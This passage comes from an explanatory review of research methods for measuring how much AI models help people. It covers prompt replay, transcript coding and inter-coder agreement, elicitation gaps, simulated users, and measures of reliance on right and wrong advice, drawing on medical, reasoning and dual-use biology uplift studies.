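Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the trial's models with newer ones. They found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled low-quality prompts much worse. Turner quotes their conclusion that the trial's models gave less help than a text-based model from 2026 could have. They suggest that future trials with more advanced models could find more uplift.

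Researchers can test how a newer model changes the advice by replaying prompts, which means sending it the messages that participants wrote in 2025 and scoring its answers against the known solution. Because the wording of the questions stays the same, the comparison isolates the quality of the advice. Replaying prompts is also inexpensive, so researchers can send each one many times and measure how often the model is right.

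Replaying both good and poor prompts shows how much a model depends on its user. The percentages here are invented:

| Share of answers that are correct | Mid-2025 model | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear prompts that include every sequence | 70% | 95% |
| Vague or incomplete prompts | 30% | 90% |

With these figures, teaching people to write clear prompts for the older model would have raised accuracy by 40 points, while giving them the newer model without changing their vague prompts would have raised it by 60. Either change would have fixed many of the same wrong answers, so researchers couldn't attribute each one to only the prompt or only the model. With the newer model, clear prompts add only 5 points, so training would help much less. If real models have improved in this way, part of the elicitation gap could close without anyone learning to prompt better.

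Researchers learn much less from replaying a whole conversation, because the participant wrote the second message in response to the old model's first answer. If they keep the old answer in the conversation, the newer model starts from the older one's mistakes. If they replace it with a new answer, the participant's next message may no longer make sense. They can replay only opening messages, but then they miss all the corrections and follow-up questions. They can also have a second AI model play the participant, but its messages may be more patient or better informed than a tired novice's.

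A replay also can't show what people would have done with the new advice. They might have ignored a correct answer, or followed it and then failed at the hands-on work. Someone who got good answers in the first week might have trusted the model more and asked it about everything else. To measure those effects, researchers need a new trial, ideally one that randomly assigns people to either an older or a newer model.

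Practical problems can distort even a simple replay. Claude's exported data did not include files, so a message such as "which of these fragments should I use?" may be missing its attachment. Leaving out such messages could change the mix of prompts considerably. If researchers replay the prompts to a public model with safety filters, which the trial's models did not have, they should count refusals separately from wrong answers. Future tests will also need new fragments, because Rodriguez and colleagues published the solution and models trained on their post may reproduce it.

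### How to code transcripts reliably

Coding a transcript means sorting its contents into categories, such as correct and incorrect advice. Coders follow a rubric, a set of written rules that define each category. Small differences in a rubric can greatly change the results. For DNA assembly, coders originally checked whether participants had *requested* the correct materials, but under the new rule they checked which fragments participants had *used*. That change, together with checking the method, moved 27 of the 77 people into a different category.

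Rubrics for advice have the same problem. A model may recommend four fragments when only two are right, or correct itself in its third answer. The rubric must specify whether these count as correct advice, and whether coders judge a single answer, a conversation or everything a participant heard before starting work.

Judging the quality of prompts is more subjective. Coders who can see that a model gave a wrong answer may decide that the prompt was poor. The finding that older models do badly on low-quality prompts would then be partly circular, because the coders used the bad answers to identify the bad prompts. Hiding the answers from coders while they rate the prompts prevents this. For the same reason, people coding an unclear notebook entry should not know whether its author succeeded.

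Expectations can also influence coders. Nine days before the reanalysis appeared, Jia and colleagues argued on behalf of SecureBio that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak barrier to misuse. The reanalysis supports that view, and Nelly Mak is an author of both pieces. This is a good reason for someone with no stake in the argument to code part of the data again, but not a reason to reject the reanalysis, particularly since the fragments in a notebook are a fairly objective fact.

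Researchers usually test a rubric by having two people code the same material independently. The share of cases on which they agree can be misleading, because coders who give most cases the same label will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label 80% of answers as wrong and agree on 76% of all answers. If they assigned labels at random at the same rates, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The rubric would need work, even though 76% sounds respectable. Even high agreement doesn't prove that the coders are right, since they can share a misunderstanding.

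Participants in the AI arm sent 23 prompts a day over about 37 sessions, for a total of more than 60,000. One coder spending a minute on each would need over 1,000 hours, so researchers will probably use a language model for at least some of the coding. It can reliably compare a recommended fragment with an answer key, but without a key it may make the same mistakes as the model it is grading. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded that their automatic grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study. They also had trouble designing rubrics, for example in dealing with the order of steps.

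Even an accurate grader can distort a comparison between models. Suppose a grader labels 90% of answers correctly, whether they are right or wrong, and that the older model is wrong 60% of the time and the newer one 10%. The older model's measured error rate would be 58%, which is close to the true rate. The newer model's would be 18%, because the grader would mark a tenth of its many correct answers as wrong. Half of the newer model's apparent errors would be false alarms. Researchers can estimate and correct for such errors by having experts check a random sample of each model's answers.

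Outsiders can rarely check this work because transcripts about producing viruses may contain dangerous advice and personal information. Hong and colleagues made their analysis plan and code public but did not list transcripts among the available data. An advisory board weighed the risks of publication before it authorized the paper. Researchers can still publish the rubric, the agreement between coders and a table that records, for each anonymous participant, whether the advice, the choice of fragments and the final result were correct. If the table covered both arms, anyone could test, without reading the transcripts, whether bad advice explains the result.

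## Written tasks where the model's own score is known

Transcript coders need an answer key to tell good advice from bad, and much laboratory work has none. Written test questions come with one. Researchers can also put the same questions to the model with no person involved, which gives them three scores to compare: people without the model, people with it, and the model alone. Uplift is the difference between the first two, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the last two:

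elicitation gap = model-alone score − score of people using the model

A model can be useful even when the gap is large. If people score 20% without the model and 50% with it, and the model alone scores 90%, the uplift is 30 points and the gap is 40. The gap is negative if people catch enough of the model's mistakes.

### Dividing a failure into stages

To succeed with the model's help, a person normally has to give it enough information, get a right answer and then adopt that answer. The chance that all of this happens is a chain of conditional probabilities, in which the vertical bar means "given":

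P(enough information) × P(right answer | enough information) × P(adopted | enough information, right answer)

People also sometimes succeed because the model answers correctly from incomplete information, or because they find the answer themselves after the model gets it wrong.

Suppose 100 people use a model that scores 90% alone. Sixty of them give it enough information, and 54 of those (90%) get a right answer from it. The other 40 leave something out, and 12 of them (30%) still get a right answer. So 66 people see a right answer, and two-thirds of them, or 44, submit it. Of the 34 who don't see one, six succeed another way. In total, 50 people succeed, a rate 40 percentage points below the model's own score.

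| Source of the difference | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with full information | 90 |
| People left out information | −24 |
| People did not adopt a right answer | −22 |
| People succeeded without a right answer from the model | +6 |
| People using the model | 50 |

Fixing a stage may not recover everything lost there. If everyone gave full information, 90 people would see a right answer, but a third of them would still not adopt it. The total would rise by about 12, to 62, even though missing information seems to account for a loss of 24. If everyone instead adopted every right answer they saw, the total would rise by 22, to 72. Doing both would raise it by about 42, to 92, which is more than the sum of the separate gains, about 34.

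This calculation holds only if improving an earlier stage leaves the later probabilities unchanged. It may change them, because people who leave out an important fact may also be worse at recognizing a right answer. The adoption rate also overstates the model's contribution, since some of the 44 would have known the answer anyway. Formal reliance measures account for this by recording each person's answer before and after the advice.

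### Where right answers were lost in a medical trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues measured several of these stages in a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The 1,298 participants, all UK adults, read short scenarios, such as one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They chose a level of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly search engines and health websites. They collected 600 responses in each arm.

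When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control arm's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, or roughly 47% of cases compared with a third. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control arm. Because assignment was random, the trial shows that giving people these models instead of their usual sources made them worse at identifying conditions.

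The researchers also searched each conversation for relevant conditions, which shows how often a right answer reached the participant.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, about 26 points were lost before a relevant condition came up in the conversation, and at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's final answer. At most about half of the participants who saw a relevant condition listed one in their final answer.

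To find out what went wrong before that point, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, so between 14 and 21 of the 30 gave the model enough information, depending on whether the later details were sufficient. If these transcripts are typical, and the models were right about 95% of the time with enough information, they must have mentioned a relevant condition in only 7% to 46% of the other conversations. This range is very rough because the sample is so small, but it suggests that missing information made the models much less likely to mention a relevant condition.

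As with the DNA fragments, it isn't always clear whether the participant or the model was at fault. Two participants described a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are symptoms of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told the first to seek emergency care and the second to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, but only the first participant had said that the headache came on suddenly, an important warning sign. A coder could blame the second participant for leaving this out, or the model for giving advice without asking how the headache started, as a doctor would have.

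The second loss is also harder to interpret than it looks, because a model can mention a condition without recommending it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of them were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. The scoring also favored long lists, because one relevant condition was enough and wrong ones carried no penalty. Part of the drop may therefore reflect participants listing fewer conditions than the models did.

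### How the model's own score depends on the question

The gap between a model's own score and the scores of people using it depends on how researchers question the model when they test it alone. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people use GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b to answer 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a standard benchmark. They also tested each model alone in two main ways. In one, the model could reply only with the letter of an answer. In the other, it could write freely, and a second model extracted its answer. The scores of people using the models differed from the letter-only scores by 21 percentage points on average, but from the free-text scores by only 10. A researcher who used the letter-only scores would have blamed users for differences that came from the test format.

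Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) make a similar objection to an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The model had to choose one of four letters and could not ask clarifying questions to fill in missing information, unlike a chatbot that a patient would use at home. Researchers who want to divide the gap into stages should therefore test the model alone under the same conditions in which it works with people.

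Even with the fairer free-text test, the model's score on a question poorly predicted how well people using the model would do on it. The correlation was about 0.45, whereas the researchers would have expected at least 0.88 if people using the model had been as accurate as the model alone. On its own, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama, but people using GPT-4o scored only 5 to 9 points higher than people using Llama.

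To find where correct answers were lost, the researchers looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in all 50 solo attempts but that a person using it got wrong. GPT-4o gave the person the right answer in only 36% of more than 300 such conversations, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. In most of these conversations, the person had not copied or closely rephrased the question, and often asked a related one that left out something essential.

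In most of these failures, therefore, the model had not given the person a right answer to adopt. In the medical trial, by contrast, at least half of the failures came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. A multiple-choice question has one right answer, which is easy to copy once the model gives it, while the models in the medical trial typically offered a couple of possibilities, and participants had to choose between them.

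People using GPT-4o also correctly answered some questions that it almost always got wrong alone. The model had given the person the right answer in 49% of these conversations, which suggests that some people's prompts worked better than the original question. But the researchers selected these conversations because the person's answer was correct, and a few would have been correct by luck.

### Simulated users

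Human participants are expensive, so some researchers replace them with a second language model that plays the user. Bean and colleagues tried this with their ten scenarios. They gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in total.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Their scores were also a poor predictor of which scenarios real participants would find hard. The two groups' scores were unrelated for relevant conditions and only weakly related for the level of care. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on the level of care, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher.

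One reason is that the simulated patients were too alike. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Real people forget symptoms, leave out different details and sometimes distrust good advice. One participant in the trial seems to have deliberately withheld information to test the model's suggestions with it later. Ten copies of GPT-4o with the same instructions are unlikely to vary in these ways, and are probably better informed than most patients.

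Chang and colleagues found that their simulated users greatly overestimated how well people would do, because they could not reproduce human mistakes. Training the simulator on real conversations about 237 of the questions raised its correlation with real users' accuracy on the remaining questions from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. But on these remaining questions, the free-text score of the model alone had a correlation of 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama, so for Llama the trained simulator was only slightly better than that score.

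### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

The medical trial found a large gap and no uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026), a study by the AI company Scale AI and SecureBio, found both a gap and a large uplift. Its 57 novice participants were given questions from eight sets of biology tasks, all of which people can do at a computer. Participants in the AI arm could use several models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The other participants could use the internet but not AI.

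The researchers assigned the study's two cohorts to conditions differently. Ten people without a science background answered many written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The alternation followed a fixed rule rather than chance, but it let the researchers compare each person with themselves. The other 47 people had a scientific or technical background and could program, and each was randomly assigned to one condition, usually for a single long task. The results on written questions therefore depend on only ten people, and the results on long tasks depend on the people in the two conditions being similar.

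Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times, although the paper describes the result as 4.16 times more accurate. Baseline accuracy was low partly because many questions required participants to pick out every correct statement from a list. On one set about practical work with pathogens, the average score rose from 0.104 to 0.413, above the 0.310 that experts scored without AI.

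The models alone often did better still, but not always.

| Set of questions | People with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| LAB-Bench (biology research skills) | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model), 0.107 (average model) |

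The first two model-alone scores appear to be those of the best model. The summary by Scale Labs, the company's research group, also compares people with the best standalone model. This is a demanding comparison, because participants did not know which model would do best. Someone who picked a model at random and copied its answers could expect only the models' average score.

The gap on the molecular biology test is too large to be mostly chance, since the design called for about 80 answers from people with models. The evidence from Humanity's Last Exam is much weaker. That set had 18 questions with one participant for each, so the score of 0.278 for people with models corresponds to five right answers, and the best model's score to about four. With 18 answers, the 95% interval for people with models runs from about 13% to 51%. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this set early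 because a few participants found some of its questions posted online. A difference of one question is little evidence for Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions.

The models alone answered the written questions from a single prompt, while people could search the web, compare several models and request a long research report from Gemini. Giving the models the same tools might have raised their scores and widened the gap. The gap might also have been larger with ordinary novices, because some participants had experience in evaluating or prompting language models.

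### What participants wrote about using the models

Zhang and colleagues tried to explain these results with the notes participants wrote after each task. They defined 28 measures. Twenty-one were yes-or-no codes for behaviors and feelings, such as asking a model for a direct answer, checking its output, correcting a major error or feeling frustrated. The other seven were numbers, such as the length of the text and the density of technical terms. Language models assigned the codes using a codebook, without being told which arm a participant was in.

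In the AI arm, 83.1% mentioned checking a model's output at least once, and 51.9% expressed doubt about which model to believe. These percentages fit 64 and 40 out of 77, but only 57 people took part in the whole study, so each combination of a person and a set of questions may have been counted separately. The verification code records only that someone reported a check, not whether the check was any good or whether it led the person to keep or abandon a right answer.

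Differences between the arms are harder to interpret because the researchers asked people in the AI arm to describe times when a model had been unhelpful or frustrating, but did not ask the control arm anything equivalent. The estimated 38.6-point rise in frustration may therefore come partly from the question. People in the AI arm also wrote more, about 92 words per response compared with 41, which gave the coders more text in which to find any behavior. Some of that text seems to have come from the models.

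The same problems affect the paper's main explanation for the uplift. Access to models raised the share of responses that mentioned correcting a major error by an estimated 37.2 percentage points (interval 5.6 to 66.5). It had no clear effect on how often people did their own research or explained their own reasoning. Zhang and colleagues infer that error correction may explain the improvement better than explanations or information gathering do.

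The estimated rise of 37 points is fragile. Only 16.9% of the AI arm and 10.3% of the control arm ever received this code, and it is hard to see how such rare events could produce so large a rise. The researchers' statistical model weights each set of questions equally, so a few responses in a small set may have had a large influence. The raw percentages are not a fair comparison of the arms, as the researchers warn, but they suggest the true effect is near the bottom of the interval.

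Even a precise estimate would not show that correcting errors raised scores. The researchers did not test this, and testing it with these data would require the strong assumptions of mediation analysis. People may also correct more errors because the model introduced more of them. Access raised expressions of gratitude by 45.0 points, more than it raised error correction, but gratitude is not a plausible cause of the right answers.

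The paper's discussion section goes further and says that greater deference to the models was associated with better performance. Its appendices do not support this, because no table relates any code to participants' scores and no code measures deference. The appendices report how access affected each code, how common each code was in the two arms, and how scores and confidence changed over time. The closest code to deference is asking a model for a direct answer, which 80.5% did at least once, but a person can ask for an answer and then reject it.

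The claim may rest on the models' scores alone. Someone who copied the best model throughout the molecular biology test would have scored about 0.492, nearly twice what participants scored. But this doesn't show that participants who deferred more did better. On Humanity's Last Exam, copying the average model would have lowered the score from 0.278 to 0.107.

If the researchers did find an association between deference and high scores, it could easily have arisen without deference helping anyone. Models are more likely to agree on easy questions, and people are more willing to accept an answer when several models agree on it. One participant wrote of not feeling stuck because the different models gave similar answers. Easy questions would therefore produce both deference and high scores. To test whether deference helps, researchers could tell a random half of participants to submit the model's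 answer unless they can point to a specific mistake in it.

The study's data suit this purpose better than the notes do. Its software logged almost every query, and participants recorded their best guess every 30 minutes. Researchers could use these records to find when a model first gave each participant a right answer and check whether the participant's next guess changed. That would divide the gap on the molecular biology test into the same stages as in the medical trial.

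### Estimating solo and assisted ability separately

Some people may be better than others at getting right answers from a model, whatever they know about the subject. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, estimate this skill separately from the ability to solve problems alone. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. In a simple version, each person has two abilities:

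log odds of success alone = solo ability − difficulty

log odds of success with AI = assisted ability − difficulty

Suppose two people each have a solo ability of 0, and a question has a difficulty of 1. Each has a 27% chance of answering it alone. If their assisted abilities are 1 and 2, their chances with the model are 50% and 73%. The second person gains twice as much, and no test of their solo ability would have predicted this difference. Because the method adjusts for difficulty, researchers can compare people who answered different questions with and without the model.

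Riedl and Weidmann analyzed answers from 667 people who worked on reasoning questions with and without AI. They estimate that GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 23. *ChatBench* used the same two models, and the two studies may share data, so they should not count as independent evidence that a stronger model adds less than its own score suggests.

Solving problems alone and solving them with AI were distinct but related abilities. People who were good at solving problems alone also did best with AI, but those who were weaker alone gained the most. Part of that pattern may be a ceiling effect, since someone who already answers 85% of questions correctly can gain at most 15 percentage points.

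Riedl and Weidmann call their result synergy because people did better with AI than without it. Other researchers use the word only when people and AI together beat both people alone and AI alone. By that standard, GPT-4o produced no synergy on the mathematics questions in *ChatBench*, where people using it did worse than the model alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that comparing only people with and without AI cannot distinguish a model that replaces people's work from one that combines with it to produce something neither the people nor the model could produce alone.

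Riedl and Weidmann look at perspective-taking, or theory of mind, to explain why some people gain more from a model. This is the ability to work out what someone else knows and adapt to it. People who were better at this scored higher with AI but not when working alone. General intelligence or effort is therefore a less likely explanation, because either should have improved solo scores too.

They also found that the models gave better responses at moments when a person showed more perspective-taking. For example, the person might explain what they had already tried and supply facts the model could not know. Comparing prompts from the same person removes the influence of stable traits, such as education or motivation, but not of things that change between questions. People who understand a question better can describe it more considerately and more completely, and the model may answer well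 only because the description is complete. A trial could separate the effect of perspective-taking from that of completeness by randomly assigning some people to training in perspective-taking and others to a form that asks them for all the facts.

### Whether the gap persists with newer models

Most of the human data in these studies involve models released in 2024 or the first half of 2025. No published trial appears to have repeated the medical study or *ChatBench* with human participants and the models of 2026. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 medical scenarios, and wrote some prompts in the style of patients' messages. But they had no human users, so their work can show how the models respond to a given message, but not what people would leave out or whether they would follow the advice.

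Better models should reduce some losses more than others. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models perform much better on poor prompts about DNA assembly. In the example with 100 people, suppose a newer model is right 80% of the time with incomplete information, instead of 30%. Then 86 people would see a right answer instead of 66. If a third of them still did not adopt it, the total would rise only from 50 to about 60, and nearly all of the remaining gap would come from people not adopting right answers. A newer model might also lead more people to adopt right answers, for example by giving one clear recommendation instead of a list, but only a trial with real users can measure that effect.

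*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, found that the best predictor of the benefit from AI was whether the person or the AI did better alone. People gained a lot when the AI was stronger and showed no clear gain when they were stronger themselves. As models improve, uplift should therefore grow on many tasks even if the elicitation gap remains. This growth is not certain, because the models in the medical trial were far better than the control arm at naming conditions and still did not help.

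The type of participant may also matter. *AutoAnalysis* found that people recruited from online work platforms tended to benefit less than others, and both the medical trial and *ChatBench* recruited from such a platform. People with a real illness might describe their symptoms more carefully than people paid a few pounds to imagine one, although they might also be more frightened.

People may also need to find out when the model was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed earlier experiments and found tentative signs that people and AI worked better together when participants learned the correct answers during the task. AI explanations were associated with better results in studies that gave this feedback and worse results in studies that did not. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences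 between the studies could be responsible. Researchers could test this by giving feedback to a random half of the people using a model, then checking whether they adopt more of its right answers and fewer of its wrong ones on new questions.

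## Acceptance of right and wrong advice

The rate at which people accept a model's advice is easy to log, but on its own it explains little about who gains. Accepting advice helps when the advice is right and the person would otherwise have been wrong, and it does harm when the advice is wrong and the person already had the right answer.

Suppose Eva and Finn each disagree with a model on 60 questions. The model is right on 40 of them, and their initial answers are right on the other 20.

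| | Eva | Finn |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 30 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 5 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| All advice accepted | 35 of 60 | 35 of 60 |
| Net gain in right answers | 25 | 5 |

Eva and Finn both accept 58% of the advice, but Eva gains five times as much. Someone who accepted all the advice would gain 20 answers. Eva gains 5 more than that by judging which advice to accept, while Finn would have done better to accept all of it.

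The rate is even less informative if the log includes questions on which the person and the model agreed from the start. If Eva and Finn each had 140 such questions, both would match the model on 175 of 200 questions, or 88%, but most of those matches would not result from the advice.

### Measures of reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave out the questions on which the person and the AI agree and propose two measures for the rest:

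relative AI reliance = times the person switched to right advice ÷ times the person started wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer ÷ times the person started right and the AI was wrong

Eva's relative AI reliance is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75, and her relative self-reliance is 15 ÷ 20, also 0.75. Finn's scores are 0.50 and 0.25. Under-reliance lowers relative AI reliance, and over-reliance lowers relative self-reliance. A perfect score is 1 on both, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt anyone will reach it in practice, partly because some AI errors follow no pattern a person could spot.

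The net gain also depends on how often the model is right. If W is the number of questions where the person starts wrong and the AI is right, and R is the number where the person starts right and the AI is wrong, then:

net gain = relative AI reliance × W − (1 − relative self-reliance) × R

If a worse model reversed the numbers, making W 20 and R 40, Eva would gain 5 answers and Finn would lose 20, even though neither had changed how they treat advice.

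Comparisons between people need care. Skilled people's first answers are wrong only on hard questions, where right answers are probably also harder to recognize, so skilled people may appear to under-rely on the model. Some differences may also be due to chance, since Eva's relative self-reliance, for example, is based on only 20 questions and has a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.89.

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way toward the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

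weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − initial estimate)

If someone expects a job to take 100 hours, the AI says 200, and they settle on 150, the weight of advice is 0.5. A value of 0 means they ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. This measure has the same weakness as the acceptance rate. If the job really takes 150 hours, moving halfway eliminated their error, but if it takes 110, their error grew from 10 hours to 40. Researchers therefore also need to compare the errors before and after the advice.

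### Why researchers record an initial answer

All these measures require the answer each person gave before seeing the advice. Without it, researchers can't tell whether someone who gave the model's wrong answer followed the advice or made the same mistake independently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, 20 of which recorded an initial answer. Asking people how much they relied on the AI is a poor substitute. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice.

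In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its cited sources and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians switched to right advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and kept their own right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong (64.6%). With only about one of those 48 cases per physician, the study can measure resistance to wrong advice for the group but can't identify the physicians who resist best.

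Physicians' responses to the AI's advice differed greatly with whether they thought the sources supported it. They switched to right advice 76.9% of the time when they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, compared with 34.0% when they thought none did. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the AI's answer, compared with 23 of 25 if they thought none did.

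The sources may have persuaded the physicians. However, the physicians rated the sources after seeing the AI's answer, and those who had already begun to doubt their own answers may have rated them more generously. The AI also made its own mistakes, perhaps more often on questions where physicians were less sure. Chanda and colleagues call for experiments that vary the answer's correctness and the citations' quality separately.

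Recording an initial answer can change what people do, because it makes them think about the question before they see the advice and may make them reluctant to back down afterwards. People may also improve an answer just by looking at it again, and Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from the AI's. Researchers could measure these effects by adding one group that answers twice without AI and another that sees the advice immediately. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnoses both when it gave the first opinion and when it gave the second. People can therefore benefit without committing to an answer first, although the order may still affect which mistakes they make.

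Many trials record only final answers. Researchers can still estimate both measures for a whole group if they decided at random when the advice would be wrong and if similar people answered the same questions without AI. Let p₀ be accuracy without AI, p₁ accuracy with right advice, and p₂ accuracy with wrong advice. Then:

relative AI reliance ≈ (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀)

relative self-reliance ≈ p₂ ÷ p₀

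These formulas assume that right advice never turns a right answer into a wrong one, and that wrong advice never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Neither assumption is certain. In the dermatology study, physicians appear to have abandoned a right answer six times even though the AI had agreed with it. Without a comparison group, researchers can only report accuracy under right and wrong advice, not how much of that accuracy is due to the advice.

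### Experiments that control whether the advice is right

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an influential early experiment with 758 management consultants. One task was a business case in which the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. The experiment showed that access to a model could make skilled professionals worse at a task, but not how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers chose a task on which AI was likely to mislead people. Current models are also far more capable than GPT-4 was.

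Later experiments have kept the questions the same and varied the advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

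Physicians offered error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the difference came entirely from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. This average includes physicians who may never have seen an error, because only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research.

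The trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. The physicians with flawed advice might still have done as well as they would have without AI.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) included that comparison. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven reasoning questions, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions, assigned to questions at random, made it give the right answer on some questions and the intuitive wrong answer, with a confident explanation, on others.

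The first experiment had 359 participants, 121 of whom worked without AI. In the third experiment, all 450 participants had the chatbot for every question except one, which measured their accuracy without it. About half of them received money for right answers and immediate feedback on each answer. The last two columns of the table use the formulas for trials without initial answers.

| | Accuracy without AI | With right advice available | With wrong advice available | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
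|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 0.47 | 0.71 |

In the first experiment, access to right advice raised accuracy by 25 points, and access to wrong advice lowered it by 14. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% on average, compared with 65% without it), although about half of its answers were wrong.

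Shaw and Nave describe participants' behavior as "cognitive surrender," which means adopting the AI's answer with little scrutiny. Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. But this is a rate of agreement, and some of them may have reached the same wrong answer on their own, since it was the one many people think of first. More than half of the answers in the group without AI were also wrong.

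The experiment allows a rough estimate of how often wrong advice kept participants from answering correctly. Participants consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the questions where it was wrong. If the chatbot's availability had no effect on the other questions, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points, where people consulted it. They therefore lost a right answer on roughly a quarter of those questions. On about half, they gave the chatbot's wrong answer but would have been wrong anyway, though they may have accepted it without thinking in those cases as well.

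The third experiment has a similar problem. Participants with incentives and feedback rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduced cognitive surrender. But incentives and feedback also raised accuracy without AI by 22 points, so these participants were more likely to know the right answer when the advice was wrong. The table shows almost no change in relative self-reliance, so participants may have become better at the questions without becoming better at judging advice. The estimate of this change is imprecise because accuracy without AI depends on one question per person, and an improvement of up to about 0.15 remains possible.

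### Who resists wrong advice

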